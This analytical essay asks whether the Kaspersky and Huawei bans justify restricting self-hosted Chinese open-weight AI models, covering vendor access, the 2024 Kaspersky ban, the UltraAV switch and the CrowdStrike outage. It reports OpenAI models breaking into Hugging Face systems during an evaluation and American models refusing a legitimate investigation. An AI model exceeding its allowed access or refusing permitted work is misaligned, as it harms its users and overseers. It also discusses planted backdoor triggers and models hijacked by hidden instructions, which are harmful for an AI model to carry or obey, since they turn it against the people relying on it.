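# Vendor Access After Delivery: Kaspersky, Huawei and Self-Hosted AI Models

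## The argument and the terms it uses

Kaspersky is a Russian maker of antivirus software. Huawei is a Chinese company that makes base stations, switches and routers for telephone and internet networks. The United States and several of its allies have restricted both, in large part because each company could still access its customers' systems long after the sale and answers to a government that might order it to do so. Chinese AI developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, now publish many of their models as files that anyone can download. American policymakers disagree about whether the reasoning behind the older restrictions applies to such a file once it is on a machine the user controls. The answer affects a good deal of business. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, put the Chinese share of global AI workloads at one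 percent in late 2024 and 30 percent by the end of 2025.

On November 20, 2026, the chairmen of two committees in the US House of Representatives, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security, released the Select Committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. In the foreword, they compare these models to equipment from Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE. That equipment was cheap and good enough, so it spread, and by the time Washington acted, removing it took years and billions of dollars.

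The usual reply is that a downloaded file has no connection to its maker. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote in Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* in May 2025 that a model's weights alone "cannot reveal anything to their creators". Jason Martin, a researcher at the security firm HiddenLayer, says in Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* that nothing intrinsic to the weights will compromise the user, and that a model on the user's own premises will not send data to China by itself.

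The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The chairmen's comparison rests mainly on adoption and the cost of removal, and the lack of a connection to the maker does not lower that cost. The reply better addresses an earlier worry. In a letter from the U.S. Senate (2025), seven senators recalled that Congress had paid to remove Huawei hardware because it could contain backdoors for Chinese espionage. They asked the Commerce Secretary about backdoors in downloadable models and, in the same list, about apps that send data to servers in China. Downloadable models and these apps are separate technical arrangements, and the argument depends on distinguishing them.

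### Kernels, telemetry, updates and weights

The kernel is the core program of an operating system such as Windows or Linux. It controls how all the other programs share the memory, processor, disks and network connection. An ordinary program, such as a word processor, has to go through the kernel to open a file, and the kernel can block it. Code with kernel-level access runs inside the kernel and can reach everything on the device. It can read any file, monitor any other program and switch off tools that might detect it. Antivirus products often have this access because they need to see anything that malicious software could touch.

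Telemetry is the data that a product sends to its supplier about the device, its files or its use. Examples include crash reports and copies of suspicious files that an antivirus program uploads for analysis. An update channel carries software from the supplier to the installed product. The product periodically contacts the supplier's server, checks for a newer version, downloads it, verifies a digital signature to confirm that the supplier issued it, and installs it, often with no one supervising. The signature check blocks files from outsiders but doesn't protect against the supplier, who holds the signing key.

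An AI language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often tens of billions of them. During training, the developer's software adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text well. After training, the weights and the architecture (the layout of the calculations that use them) determine how the model responds to what a user types. Developers keep the weights of closed models private and publish those of open-weight models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) distinguishes a third class, open-source models, whose developers also disclose information about the training data and the code that produced the weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model therefore gets the weights but usually not a full record of how they were produced.

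A self-hosted model runs from a downloaded copy on infrastructure that the user controls. Hugging Face, an American company that distributes AI models, used one in July 2026 after OpenAI models broke into its systems during an OpenAI evaluation. The company had more than 17,000 recorded actions to review, but the leading American models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. Uren (2026) observed in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that this allowed the company to guarantee that none of its sensitive data had to go elsewhere. Only users with the necessary hardware can self-host a model, a condition that Webster (2026) includes in his definition of open weights in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*.

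With a hosted service, the model runs on someone else's servers and the user reaches it through an app, a website or a programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The host receives every question, but it may not be the company that made the model. An American cloud company can offer a Chinese model from American data centres, for example, and the cloud company then handles the questions while the Chinese developer ordinarily does not. The same brand name often covers several of these arrangements. "DeepSeek" may mean a phone app that sends the user's words to China, or a copy of the model on a hospital's own server. Fedasiuk judges that most users of Chinese open-weight models run them locally, but that many others do not.

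In either setting, few people use a model without agent software, the programs that let it use tools, run code, read files and browse the web. This software may come from a different supplier and may have its own update channel.

### Ongoing access

Ongoing access is a supplier's technical ability to affect or observe a customer's system after delivery. It divides into three powers.

- The power to read is the ability to collect data from the system. A smart television that reports a household's viewing to the manufacturer gives the manufacturer this power.
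- The power to change is the ability to alter what runs on the system. A phone that installs new software overnight may behave differently in the morning, and the owner had little say in the difference.
- The power to withhold is the ability to deny updates or service. When the maker of a doorbell camera shuts down the servers behind it, the customer is left with a plastic button.

A supplier can have one of these kinds of access without the others. Telemetry alone only lets the supplier read data from a machine. An update channel is more useful to a supplier, who can use it to change what runs on the machine, can usually add a function that reads data from it, and can also stop sending updates. Kernel-level access determines how much of the machine an existing connection exposes to the supplier, but does not itself open a connection.

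By this definition, a vendor has access if it is able to get in, whether or not it does. A former landlord who kept a key has access to the flat even if she never goes in. This matters for the historical cases, where there is less proof of misuse than of capability.

Legal jurisdiction, by contrast, is a government's power to give a supplier orders. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to assist state intelligence work, and Fedasiuk bases much of his concern about Chinese models on this law. But a government can only make a company do what the company is able to do. If Moonshot has no way into a customer's server, Beijing cannot get in by giving Moonshot an order. Jurisdiction still matters before a model is released, when a government could order the developer to plant something in it.

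In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate's intelligence committee, warned that open Chinese weights may contain backdoors and that audits give limited assurance (Cotton, 2026). A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted before delivery, that appears only when a chosen input or condition, called the trigger, activates it. Self-hosting does not remove a backdoor, but the maker must choose it before release, without knowing who will download the file or what they will be doing with it in three years, and cannot revise the copies afterwards. A supplier with an update channel can wait, choose one customer, and send that customer a tailored update. However, anyone who can later put the trigger in front of the model, for instance on a web page it reads, regains some of the control over timing that the maker gave up at release.

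Finally, commercial dependence is the difficulty of doing without a supplier. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, considers this the main danger of Chinese models. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) argues that countries come to depend more on the next release than on the weights they already have. This resembles the power to withhold, but a supplier's refusal is a use of technical power only if it makes the installed product stop working or lose its function. If the product runs exactly as before and the customer merely misses something better, the power is commercial. Refusing to supply descriptions of new viruses is a use of technical power, because antivirus software soon loses its function without them. With a self-hosted model, the supplier's power is mostly commercial, although the model also goes out of date.

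A vendor can also keep some control through its licence. Moonshot's licence for its Kimi K3 model requires large hosting businesses to reach a separate agreement with the company. Moonshot would have to enforce that term through legal action, because it cannot remotely shut off a model that others host.

### The argument in four steps

Lambert and Martin each make their point in a sentence or two, without discussing Kaspersky or Huawei. The full argument against applying those precedents to self-hosted AI models is as follows.

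1. Kaspersky's and Huawei's leverage over their customers came from ongoing access.
2. A self-hosted model gives its maker no ongoing access.
3. A precedent carries over to a new case only where its source of leverage is present.
4. So these precedents do not carry over to self-hosted weights.

The conclusion does not show that the weights are safe, and it does not cover the DeepSeek app or any other hosted service. A government could accept all four steps and still restrict Chinese weights for another reason, such as suspected backdoors, but it would need separate evidence. The argument also requires a strong reading of its first premise, in which Huawei's leverage came entirely from access. If some of that leverage came from customers' dependence, the third premise does not remove that part, and some of the precedent still applies.

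The first premise is historical. The evidence for it is what the products could technically do, the reasons governments gave for acting, and what the suppliers did with their access. Sharma disputes the premise for Huawei. She notes that there is no publicly confirmed case of state espionage through a Huawei backdoor, and concludes that "The dependency was the power." The lack of a confirmed case proves less than she suggests, because a government may reasonably act on what a supplier could do. Her claim about dependency is better supported. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, approved costs then rose to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished. The cost and delay reflect dependence, and would be much the same if Huawei had never been able to log in to the equipment. Yet Sharma accepts the second premise for the model file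 itself, which she calls "genuinely unlike a Huawei switch". She thinks the telecom comparison holds for the chips, cloud services and training programmes that Chinese firms sell around the weights.

Engineers can test the second premise directly by inspecting the file and the program that loads it, recording the machine's network traffic, or unplugging the network cable to see whether the model still answers. HiddenLayer's forensic analysis of DeepSeek-R1, which Gradient Flow cites in support of Martin, found no country-specific backdoors. That result concerns flaws present at delivery more than vendor access afterward, and a search that finds no backdoor is weak evidence that none exists. The premise is most open to doubt in the software surrounding the file. Lambert himself wrote in Interconnects that models that use tools may execute code on a company's own systems, which he considered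 a more immediate worry than the weights.

No measurement can settle the third premise, because it is a principle about how to reason from one case to another. The relevant evidence is the text of the earlier restrictions and the reasons for them. Daniel Remler, a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is a published opponent of the argument. His *Red Lines* (2026) examines the national security risks of Chinese AI, and *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published in Just Security that August, discusses remedies. He concedes nearly all of the second premise, agreeing that users can run open weights entirely on American hardware, so no data flows to China and nobody in Beijing can manipulate an API. He writes that this is not enough, because a local copy still repeats Communist Party positions, Chinese models are unusually easy to hijack with instructions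 hidden in their input, and one of them wrote less secure code when the prompt touched on politically sensitive subjects. All of these are properties of the file on the day of its release. They may justify restrictions in their own right, but they don't refute the second premise.

Remler disagrees with the argument over precedent. He proposes the Commerce Department's 2024 ban on Kaspersky as a model for designating developers such as Moonshot, based on their ties to Chinese security services. By his own account in Just Security, though, the department relied on two facts together: Russian law could compel Kaspersky to cooperate, and Kaspersky's software had privileged access to its users' systems. A developer's ties to the security services correspond only to the first fact. To extend the ban to self-hosted weights, he would have to show that jurisdiction is enough without access. His other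 precedent, a January 2025 rule against Chinese and Russian technology in cars, covers connected vehicles, which exchange data with the outside world while in use. It seems to support him more than the Kaspersky ban does only in that it applies to a whole category of products according to who has jurisdiction over the supplier.

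## Kaspersky: privileges, telemetry and updates

Most of the Commerce Department's 2024 objections to Kaspersky's software apply to antivirus software in general. American companies sell products with the same privileges, telemetry and updates, but unlike them, Kaspersky answers to the Russian government.

### What antivirus software does on a computer

An antivirus program has to examine a file before it can do harm. On Windows, most products do this with drivers, small programs that run inside the kernel. When a browser saves a downloaded file, the kernel notifies the antivirus driver, the product scans the file, and the driver can block it if the scan finds something malicious. The process is similar when a program is about to start.

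Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) lists other reasons for working in the kernel. A driver can load early enough in the computer's startup to catch malware that hides there. It is also harder for attackers to switch off, even if they have administrator rights. Some work, such as inspecting heavy network traffic, may run faster. *Tech Analysis*, by the American security company CrowdStrike, gives the example of ransomware that can encrypt a victim's files in a way that shows up only as the kernel's own transfers between memory and disk, which an ordinary program cannot practically monitor. Sophos, a British competitor, lists five kernel drivers in its Windows software, two for files and programs, two for network traffic and one for startup.

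Commerce wrote that antivirus software "necessarily" operates at the kernel level. This fairly described the main Windows products in 2024, but kernel access is not strictly necessary. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft announced a private preview of features that let antivirus products run outside the kernel, as ordinary apps do. Such a product might have narrower access, but it would still need to read the user's files and receive updates.

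Those updates are either signature updates, which add descriptions of newly discovered malware to a database on the device, or codebase updates, which replace parts of the program itself. An outage caused by CrowdStrike in July 2024 suggests that signature updates can also do harm. CrowdStrike sent its customers a content file that changed how its software monitored one Windows feature. A driver already in the kernel read the file, tried to use an invalid memory address and crashed the computer. Microsoft confirmed this from crash reports. CrowdStrike caused the crashes by mistake and without replacing the driver, but a supplier could do damage deliberately in the same way.

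### The Kaspersky Security Network

Preparing and uploading a new entry to a signature database takes hours, according to a white paper by Kaspersky (2018), whereas the Kaspersky Security Network (KSN), the company's cloud service, can protect users within minutes of an attack. When the product finds something suspicious that its local database does not cover, it sends information about it to Kaspersky's servers. If the company already knows the threat, the servers return a verdict at once. Otherwise an automated system analyses the data and passes any cases it cannot settle to human analysts. Kaspersky then records the file or web address as malicious or legitimate, and other users benefit from the result.

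In 2018 the back-end servers for this system were in Russia, where most of the company's anti-malware researchers worked. By 2024 Kaspersky was processing North American users' threat data in Switzerland.

How much a device sends depends on its settings. Kaspersky describes a basic mode, in its documentation for a business product, that mostly transmits web addresses and hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents that lets the server recognise a known file without receiving it. The extended mode can also transmit files "wholly or partially", packets of network traffic, suspicious emails, user account names, and a list of installed software along with any vulnerabilities the product has found.

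Business customers could turn KSN off or monitor what it sent. They could also buy a private version, which Kaspersky (2017) advertised as sharing no data outside the corporate network. These customers therefore partly controlled what the company could read.

But once a customer had switched KSN on, Kaspersky decided what counted as suspicious through threat indicators, the descriptions that the software compares with what it finds on the device. Commerce objected that these indicators are proprietary, that Kaspersky can change them daily, and that it could use them to search users' data for sensitive information. The concern is technically plausible. An indicator that matches a phrase in a government document would work in much the same way as one that matches malicious code, and the user would see nothing unusual. Kaspersky points to an independent assessment that found it was one of only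 six vendors that let customers inspect virus definitions. That might help a large organisation with skilled staff, but few customers could keep up with a list that changes every day.

### The NSA files and the 2017 federal ban

The best-known allegation against Kaspersky is that Russian government hackers used its antivirus software to steal classified material from the home computer of a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. *Biden bans Kaspersky* (2024) recounts the 2017 news reports that made this allegation.

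Kaspersky investigated what appears to be the same incident. According to its report, which Risky Business quotes in *Kaspersky finally evicted from the US*, the product detected malware from the Equation Group, Kaspersky's name for hackers whom researchers generally identify with the NSA. It then flagged a compressed archive of unknown malware and sent it to the company's analysts. The archive contained malware source code and several Word documents with classification markings. Kaspersky says that its chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, ordered the source code deleted and that the company did not share the archive with anyone.

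By Kaspersky's account, its software sent classified documents from an American's computer to Kaspersky, a Russian company, while working as designed. The public record does not establish that Kaspersky gave them to Russian intelligence or knew of any theft. The software had also found a backdoor on the same computer, from a pirated copy of Microsoft Office, that could have given someone else access. Outsiders cannot check that Kaspersky deleted what it says it deleted.

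In September 2017, before these reports appeared, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky products. Congress then banned federal use in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2018. Contractors also may not supply Kaspersky products to agencies or use them in government work, according to *Growing Technology Supply Chain Risks*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Kaspersky challenged the restrictions in court and lost, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). A 2017 intelligence memo on the company later became public, but it is heavily redacted, according to *2017 ODNI Memo on Kaspersky Labs* (Schneier, 2024), so it does little to establish what the government knew.

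The government still uses such orders. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, from federal systems. *US order to purge Acronis tied to years of scrutiny over Russian ties* (DiMolfetta, 2026) traces that decision through several administrations.

The 2017 measures left private customers free to buy Kaspersky's software. Best Buy and Office Depot stopped selling it, but one security researcher said most consumers had no need to be alarmed (Pisani and Nakashima, 2017, *Confusion hits consumer market over US ban of Kaspersky*).

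### The Final Determination of June 2024

Commerce used a 2019 executive order to restrict private customers' dealings with Kaspersky. The order lets it block technology transactions with suppliers under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. The law firm Covington notes that the rule for applying the order defines a transaction to include "ongoing activities" such as software updates and data transmission. The definition also covers ordinary purchases and installation, and officials weigh whether a threat is discrete or persistent. The legal power therefore does not depend on ongoing access, although Commerce's reasons for using it against Kaspersky mostly do.

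The Justice Department referred Kaspersky to the Commerce Department in August 2021. Commerce subpoenaed the company in May 2022, gave it an initial determination in October 2023, and received its written response in January 2024. In June 2024, Commerce announced its decision, the first of its kind, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024). The document describes what Russia could do through Kaspersky but cites no case in which Russia had done so. The Bureau's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024), issued the same day, goes further and says that three Kaspersky companies were put on a trade blacklist for cooperating with Russian military and intelligence authorities. It gives no details of the cooperation.

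Commerce's determination begins with Russia's jurisdiction over Kaspersky. The company develops much of its software in Russia, a Russian company holds its intellectual property, and Eugene Kaspersky, the majority owner, lives there. Russian law requires companies to assist the FSB, the domestic security service. According to an expert report that Commerce cites, they may also have to install equipment that the FSB supplies. Kaspersky disputed none of this. It offered to change its American operations and staffing, but Commerce replied that employees in Russia could still access the systems remotely. Officials were worried about what Russian law could make Kaspersky do with its access. They concluded that Moscow could exploit sensitive information on customers' devices, or insert malware through signature and source code updates.

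Commerce also argued that Kaspersky could use kernel-level access to inspect customers' files, modify the software to reroute data to Russia, and use KSN to target particular information. Kaspersky replied that its staff in Russia saw only aggregated data or data they could not attribute to an individual. Commerce doubted this. It said that the company's leaders could change its internal data policies at any time, that engineers could get around those policies by designing vulnerabilities into the code, and that the data listed in Kaspersky's licence agreement, such as device identifiers and location, could together identify a person.

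The point about internal policies seems to me the strongest of these, because a promise not to look at data does not remove the ability to look. Commerce's mention of a function that can operate a device's camera is weaker, because that function belongs to an Android app and is meant to help people find a lost phone.

Finally, Commerce found that Kaspersky could install malicious software, or delay signature updates to chosen customers and leave them exposed to an attack that Russia was preparing. Such a delay would illustrate the power to withhold, since the installed program would keep running but would not recognise the malware used in the attack. Commerce added that other companies build Kaspersky's code into their own products, so some customers might face all these risks without knowing they had Kaspersky software.

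### Kaspersky's proposed safeguards

Kaspersky (2024) replied that Commerce had acted on "theoretical concerns" and the geopolitical climate, and had not comprehensively evaluated the products. The complaint about politics may have some merit, since AV-Comparatives (2023), which tests antivirus products, noted later indications that an earlier German government warning against Kaspersky might have been politically motivated. But that is weak evidence about the American decision. Also, a concern about capability is theoretical almost by definition until somebody uses the capability.

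Kaspersky's more substantial defence was a plan for outside control, which its chief executive set out in *A shield of trust*. The company would process a country's data locally, with local staff, and restrict access from abroad. An independent reviewer would check that the data arriving from users contained nothing personal or protected, and would also check new code and threat databases on their way out. Yuliya Shlychkova, a Kaspersky vice president, described this to TechRadar, in *Kaspersky offered third-party review of code before ban from US markets*, as checking a "two-way stream". In the strictest version, no update could reach customers until the reviewer had approved and signed it. The reviewer would have the full source code and a copy of Kaspersky's build system, and could compile the program independently to compare it with what the company shipped.

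Eugene Kaspersky says that Commerce "simply ignored" the proposal. Commerce says that it considered each measure, alone and in combination, and explained its reasons in an appendix. The appendix is confidential because it contains business information, so outsiders cannot tell how carefully officials dealt with the strictest version. The published reasons are short:

- The measures did not adequately address vulnerabilities that might enter the software during design, most of which takes place outside the United States.
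- They did not address the deliberate withholding of new signatures.
- They did not address the misuse of kernel-level access for other purposes.

The objection about withholding is hard to answer because a reviewer can block a bad update but cannot make Kaspersky send a good one, or know about a detection signature the company has withheld. Design flaws are a harder question. A reviewer with the source code would find some of them, but a deliberate flaw can look exactly like an honest mistake, and a large program contains many honest mistakes.

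IT-Online reports that auditors found Kaspersky's controls over automatic database updates satisfactory. The finding offers some reassurance about intruders and careless employees, but much less about an order from the state, which could require the company to change those controls.

Still, Commerce may have demanded too much. On data access, it objected that none of the proposals was "completely effective", a standard that no security measure meets. Local processing and a reviewer with a veto would have removed much of Kaspersky's freedom to read data from customers' machines and change the software running on them. A government that trusted Kaspersky a little more, or had fewer alternatives, could reasonably have accepted the plan.

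### Persistent access and designed-in flaws

Two details in the determination complicate the first premise of the argument about self-hosted models, that the suppliers' leverage came from ongoing access.

In response to Kaspersky's safeguards against malicious code, Commerce officials wrote that Kaspersky does not have to insert malware, because its "persistent access to devices" lets it tell other attackers what is on them. Suppose Kaspersky's researchers discover an unpublished flaw in a popular accounting program, and the company's data show which customers run the affected version. Russian intelligence could obtain details of the flaw and the list of customers, then break in through the accounting program. A reviewer looking for malicious Kaspersky updates would find nothing wrong, because the attack would not require any.

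This supports the premise, but shifts the emphasis from changing software to reading data. Someone else carries out the break-in, using information that the product continually sends to the supplier. The supplier's access to that data is enough to expose customers, even if it never misuses its ability to change their software. The developer of a self-hosted model receives no such data, so it cannot compile a list of who runs the model, on what machines, or alongside which other programs.

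The other detail is the reference to vulnerabilities that engineers design into the source code. Such a flaw is already in the product at delivery, so it needs no later update, and it may not need a connection to the supplier either. Antivirus software scans files from strangers, including email attachments, so an attacker who knows about a flaw in the scanner may be able to exploit it by sending the right file. The flaw gives leverage without ongoing access, which the strong form of the premise does not account for. The closest equivalent in an AI model is a backdoor planted before release.

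This damages the premise only to the extent that Commerce's case rested on such flaws, and I think they were a fairly small part of it. Officials raised them mainly to explain why internal policies and outside reviews would not make Kaspersky's access safe. They did not argue that the software would be too dangerous to keep if Kaspersky could no longer reach it. The premise therefore needs to be qualified. Kaspersky's leverage came mostly from ongoing access, but some of it could have been present from the start.

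### What the ban stopped and what it allowed

From July 20, 2024, the Commerce Department barred Kaspersky from making new agreements with American customers for the banned products. From September 29, Kaspersky could no longer send them signature or codebase updates or operate KSN on their systems, and nobody could resell its software in the United States or build it into other products. Commerce set the later date to give people time to find alternatives, and in those weeks Kaspersky replaced many customers' software with another company's product.

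Customers could legally keep using the old program. *Federal Ban of Kaspersky Sales Cites 'Unacceptable' Security Risk* (Campus Technology, 2024) reported that Kaspersky did not have to destroy the data it already held on them either. The Commerce Department urged people to switch, but the danger it described in its press release was a lack of protection once the updates stopped. In effect, the department cut the connection to the supplier and left the installed copies in place.

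That choice suggests officials did not think the copies themselves were the main problem. It is not conclusive, because searching millions of private computers for old antivirus software would have been impractical and unpopular. In 2017 the government had required removal from its own machines, where this was easier to enforce.

Commerce also exempted Kaspersky's threat intelligence, training and consulting services, as long as they are "purely informational or educational in nature". Kaspersky (2024) said that it would continue to sell them in the United States. If jurisdiction alone had been enough for a ban, the ban should have covered these services too, since they come from the same company under the same Russian laws. A Russian-controlled supplier could still mislead its customers, for example by leaving Russian hackers out of a report, but Commerce was apparently willing to let American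 buyers judge that risk for themselves.

Commerce may instead have exempted these services because the emergency-powers statute behind the order does not let the president block imports of informational materials. The determination does not explain the exemption, so I treat the exemption as evidence that Commerce did not regard every Kaspersky product as equally dangerous, but not as proof of a general principle.

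The exemption also does not simply separate one-off purchases from continuing supply. Kaspersky (2025) lists KSN among the sources of its threat data feeds and shows the feeds going into customers' own security tools, such as firewalls. A customer who connects a feed to a firewall still depends on Kaspersky for fresh information, and a false entry could block a legitimate website. But the feed does not require a Kaspersky program with privileged access to the customer's computers. A self-hosted model is similar in some ways, since it is also a file of data that needs no connection back to its maker. However, the model's answers may become code or decisions that nobody checks, so its maker cannot claim the exemption merely because weights are data.

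## The 2024 replacement of Kaspersky with UltraAV

In September 2024, Kaspersky sent its American customers an update that replaced its antivirus program on their Windows computers with another company's product, UltraAV. Many learned of the change when they next turned on their computers. The Commerce Department had announced its ban on Kaspersky three months earlier, so the switch played no part in that decision. Commerce had argued that Kaspersky could change what ran on its customers' machines, and the switch later demonstrated this to about a million people.

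### September 5 to September 29

In July, Kaspersky had said it would honour existing contracts until the ban on updates took effect. It then made an agreement for its home users with Pango Group, the American owner of UltraAV and several virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's internet traffic through the provider's servers. Pango had split from Aura, a consumer security firm, on September 3. Kaspersky had already licensed a Pango VPN for its own security bundle, according to SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky, Pango Respond to User Backlash as Transition to UltraAV Nearly Complete*. In Axios' *Kaspersky offloads U.S. antivirus customers to Pango Group* (2024), published on September 5, Pango's president, Neill Feather, put the number of new users at roughly one million and said "there's really no action required by customers".

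Kaspersky emailed its customers the same day. According to SC Media's *Kaspersky automatically installs UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines*, the email told them to expect messages from UltraAV "with instructions on how to activate your new account". Customers could reasonably have assumed that nothing would change until they followed those instructions. UltraAV sent none before the switch. In TechRadar's *US Kaspersky customers report replacement antivirus forcibly installed following ban*, its spokesperson said that Kaspersky managed the switch and that UltraAV could contact people only once they had become its customers.

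Kaspersky also put a notice inside its program. In it, the company told users that UltraAV would activate automatically on their devices, but did not tell them that an update would make the switch without asking, according to heise online's *Kaspersky customers in the USA are automatically switched to UltraAV*. For a small group of free users who had never given Kaspersky an email address, this notice was the only direct warning.

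The switch began on September 17 with users of the free version. Paying customers followed from September 19, the date given in most news reports. On Windows, the update deleted Kaspersky, installed UltraAV and carried over the customer's subscription at the same price. Customers who had subscribed to Kaspersky's VPN also found UltraVPN on their computers. They had not chosen either product. In customer information reproduced in Neowin's *Kaspersky users suddenly finding "UltraAV" automatically installed on their PC, here's why*, UltraAV describes itself as a US company and UltraVPN as a "Panama-based entity". Some users noticed that an Indian firm, Max Secure Software, had signed the installer. Aura had bought that firm a couple of years earlier, and SecurityWeek reported that UltraAV's scanning engine apparently came from it.

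People with Macs, Android phones or iPhones, and some with very old Windows versions of Kaspersky, had to install UltraAV themselves by following a link in an email or instructions in the Kaspersky app. Phones and Macs were probably treated differently because phone operating systems generally stop one app from installing another without the user's approval, and recent versions of macOS make users approve the deep system access that security software needs. If so, how much a supplier can change depends partly on what the operating system allows.

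Some people said UltraAV came back after they uninstalled it and restarted their computers. Pango acknowledged problems for "a small number" of customers and said it was releasing patches. One user on Kaspersky's forum uninstalled UltraAV after first removing Kaspersky's entry from the Windows list of programs, while others had no trouble. This suggests a leftover installer more than a program designed to resist removal, but a forum post is weak evidence.

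On September 21, a Kaspersky employee posted the company's official statement on the forum. The Hacker News' *Kaspersky Exits U.S* (2024) quotes the company as saying the update ensured users "would not experience a gap in protection" when Kaspersky left the market.

The companies moved the remaining customers in waves and planned to finish by September 29. Kaspersky had said the ban on updates would start on September 30, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. Prohibition* sets it a day earlier, at the start of September 29. The Bureau let Kaspersky send codebase updates to existing customers until then so that they had time to find an alternative. Kaspersky used that permission to deliver a replacement it had chosen itself.

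### "Total control of your machine"

Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA, wrote on X that the switch showed why "handing root-level access to Kaspersky was a huge risk". Root-level access means full administrative control of a computer. "They had total control of your machine," he added in the post, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky's US Exit Sparks Outrage as UltraAV Takes Over Systems Without Consent*. Eva Galperin, cybersecurity director at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did not object to Kaspersky uninstalling its own software, but she called it "bananas" to install another company's without warning or consent.

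Kaspersky and Pango defended the automatic replacement on practical grounds. Pango told SecurityWeek that most antivirus users are not technically skilled and pay little attention to the product, so any extra step would have left many of them unprotected. This argument has some merit, since the complaints suggest that many customers had missed or ignored two weeks of notices, and they would probably have ignored a request to install UltraAV as well.

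The defence explains why the companies wanted a default but not why they gave people no chance to refuse it on the screen. Kaspersky could have shown a message offering UltraAV, with a button to decline, and installed it for anyone who had not answered after a week. Instead, customers who did not want UltraAV had to contact Kaspersky's customer service beforehand and cancel their subscriptions. Most people who refused UltraAV would still have had protection, because Windows includes Microsoft's own antivirus program, which normally turns on when no other is active. Pango also had a commercial reason to prefer an automatic switch, since it would start billing the paying customers in October.

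Kaspersky also argued that the regulations "required the discontinuation of our products' functionality". That was true of the cloud service and the updates. But the ban did not require Kaspersky to delete the installed program, which customers could legally keep, or require anyone to install UltraAV.

It is less clear whether customers had consented in some earlier document. Under the licence for Security Cloud 18, an older consumer product, users might receive automatic updates and the latest versions of the software from Kaspersky "or its Partners". If the 2024 licences had similar terms, customers had agreed in general to let Kaspersky change its program, but it is a stretch to call another company's antivirus the latest version of Kaspersky's. Even if the terms did cover the switch, customers had accepted them months or years earlier, and nobody had asked them about this particular change.

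### What the switch proves

The replacement leaves little doubt that Kaspersky could change what ran on its customers' computers. Within days, the company removed one privileged program and installed another on at least hundreds of thousands of machines, while many of their owners were asleep.

The replacement is poor evidence of hostile intent. Kaspersky announced the agreement, named the company taking over and removed its own software from the computers. Axios pointed out that customers would no longer be using any of the Russian company's technology, which is roughly what Washington wanted. An intelligence service with access to a million American computers would have little reason to hand them to an American firm. The episode is also not evidence of whether Kaspersky had ever misused its power to read customers' data.

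People noticed this update largely because UltraAV had an unfamiliar name and its own icon, and some customers took it for malware. A malicious update could have kept Kaspersky's name and icon and changed only what the program did, so customers would have had no reason to go to Reddit. The public reaction is therefore weak evidence of how quickly anyone would detect the kind of change that Commerce feared.

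Joyce described Kaspersky's access accurately, but its rivals have the same access, and TechRadar noted that the anti-cheat software that comes with some video games does too. A supplier doesn't need code in the kernel to replace one program with another, as Kaspersky did. An updater with administrator rights can do it, and many ordinary products have one.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 19, 2024 had come two months earlier, from an American company that was not under comparable suspicion. Its security software compares activity on a computer with patterns that the company sends out. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of pattern the company had introduced that February. Patterns of this type had 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no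 harm for months because every such pattern accepted anything in the last field. Then CrowdStrike sent one that required a specific value there. The company's automatic checker had approved it because the checker's design wrongly assumed that all 21 values would be present. The missing value led to an invalid memory access that crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it reached about 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than one percent of all Windows machines, but more than eight times the number of customers Kaspersky moved to UltraAV. Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed, and Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand. Ten days later, about 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations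 were back online.

CrowdStrike's customers, which included large organisations with staff who manage updates, had more control than Kaspersky's home users. They could keep their computers one or two versions behind the newest release of the program. That setting did not cover pattern files, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), so an administrator who delayed every new version could still receive the bad file within minutes. The unaffected computers included those that were switched off or disconnected during the 78 minutes.

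Kaspersky mocked its competitor CrowdStrike the same day. *Global outage due to Friday’s release of CrowdStrike* (2024) said that CrowdStrike had broken the unspoken rule against releasing anything on a Friday and had sent out "a tiny driver". CrowdStrike says the file was configuration data, not code or a driver.

In both incidents, the supplier could change customers' machines faster than the customers could react, although CrowdStrike made a mistake and Kaspersky acted deliberately. This supports the claim that Kaspersky's leverage came from ongoing access. It also means that the UltraAV switch cannot by itself justify treating Kaspersky differently from CrowdStrike. To justify the different treatment, Commerce needed its argument about Russian jurisdiction, which the switch neither strengthened nor weakened.

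Suppliers can also give up some of this power. After the outage, CrowdStrike began sending pattern files to small groups of computers first and let customers choose when and where to install them. An administrator can now try a file on a few machines before the rest receive it, though the rest have no protection against the newest attacks while they wait. Under the strictest version of the safeguards Kaspersky had offered Commerce, an outside reviewer would have had to sign the UltraAV update before it reached any customer.

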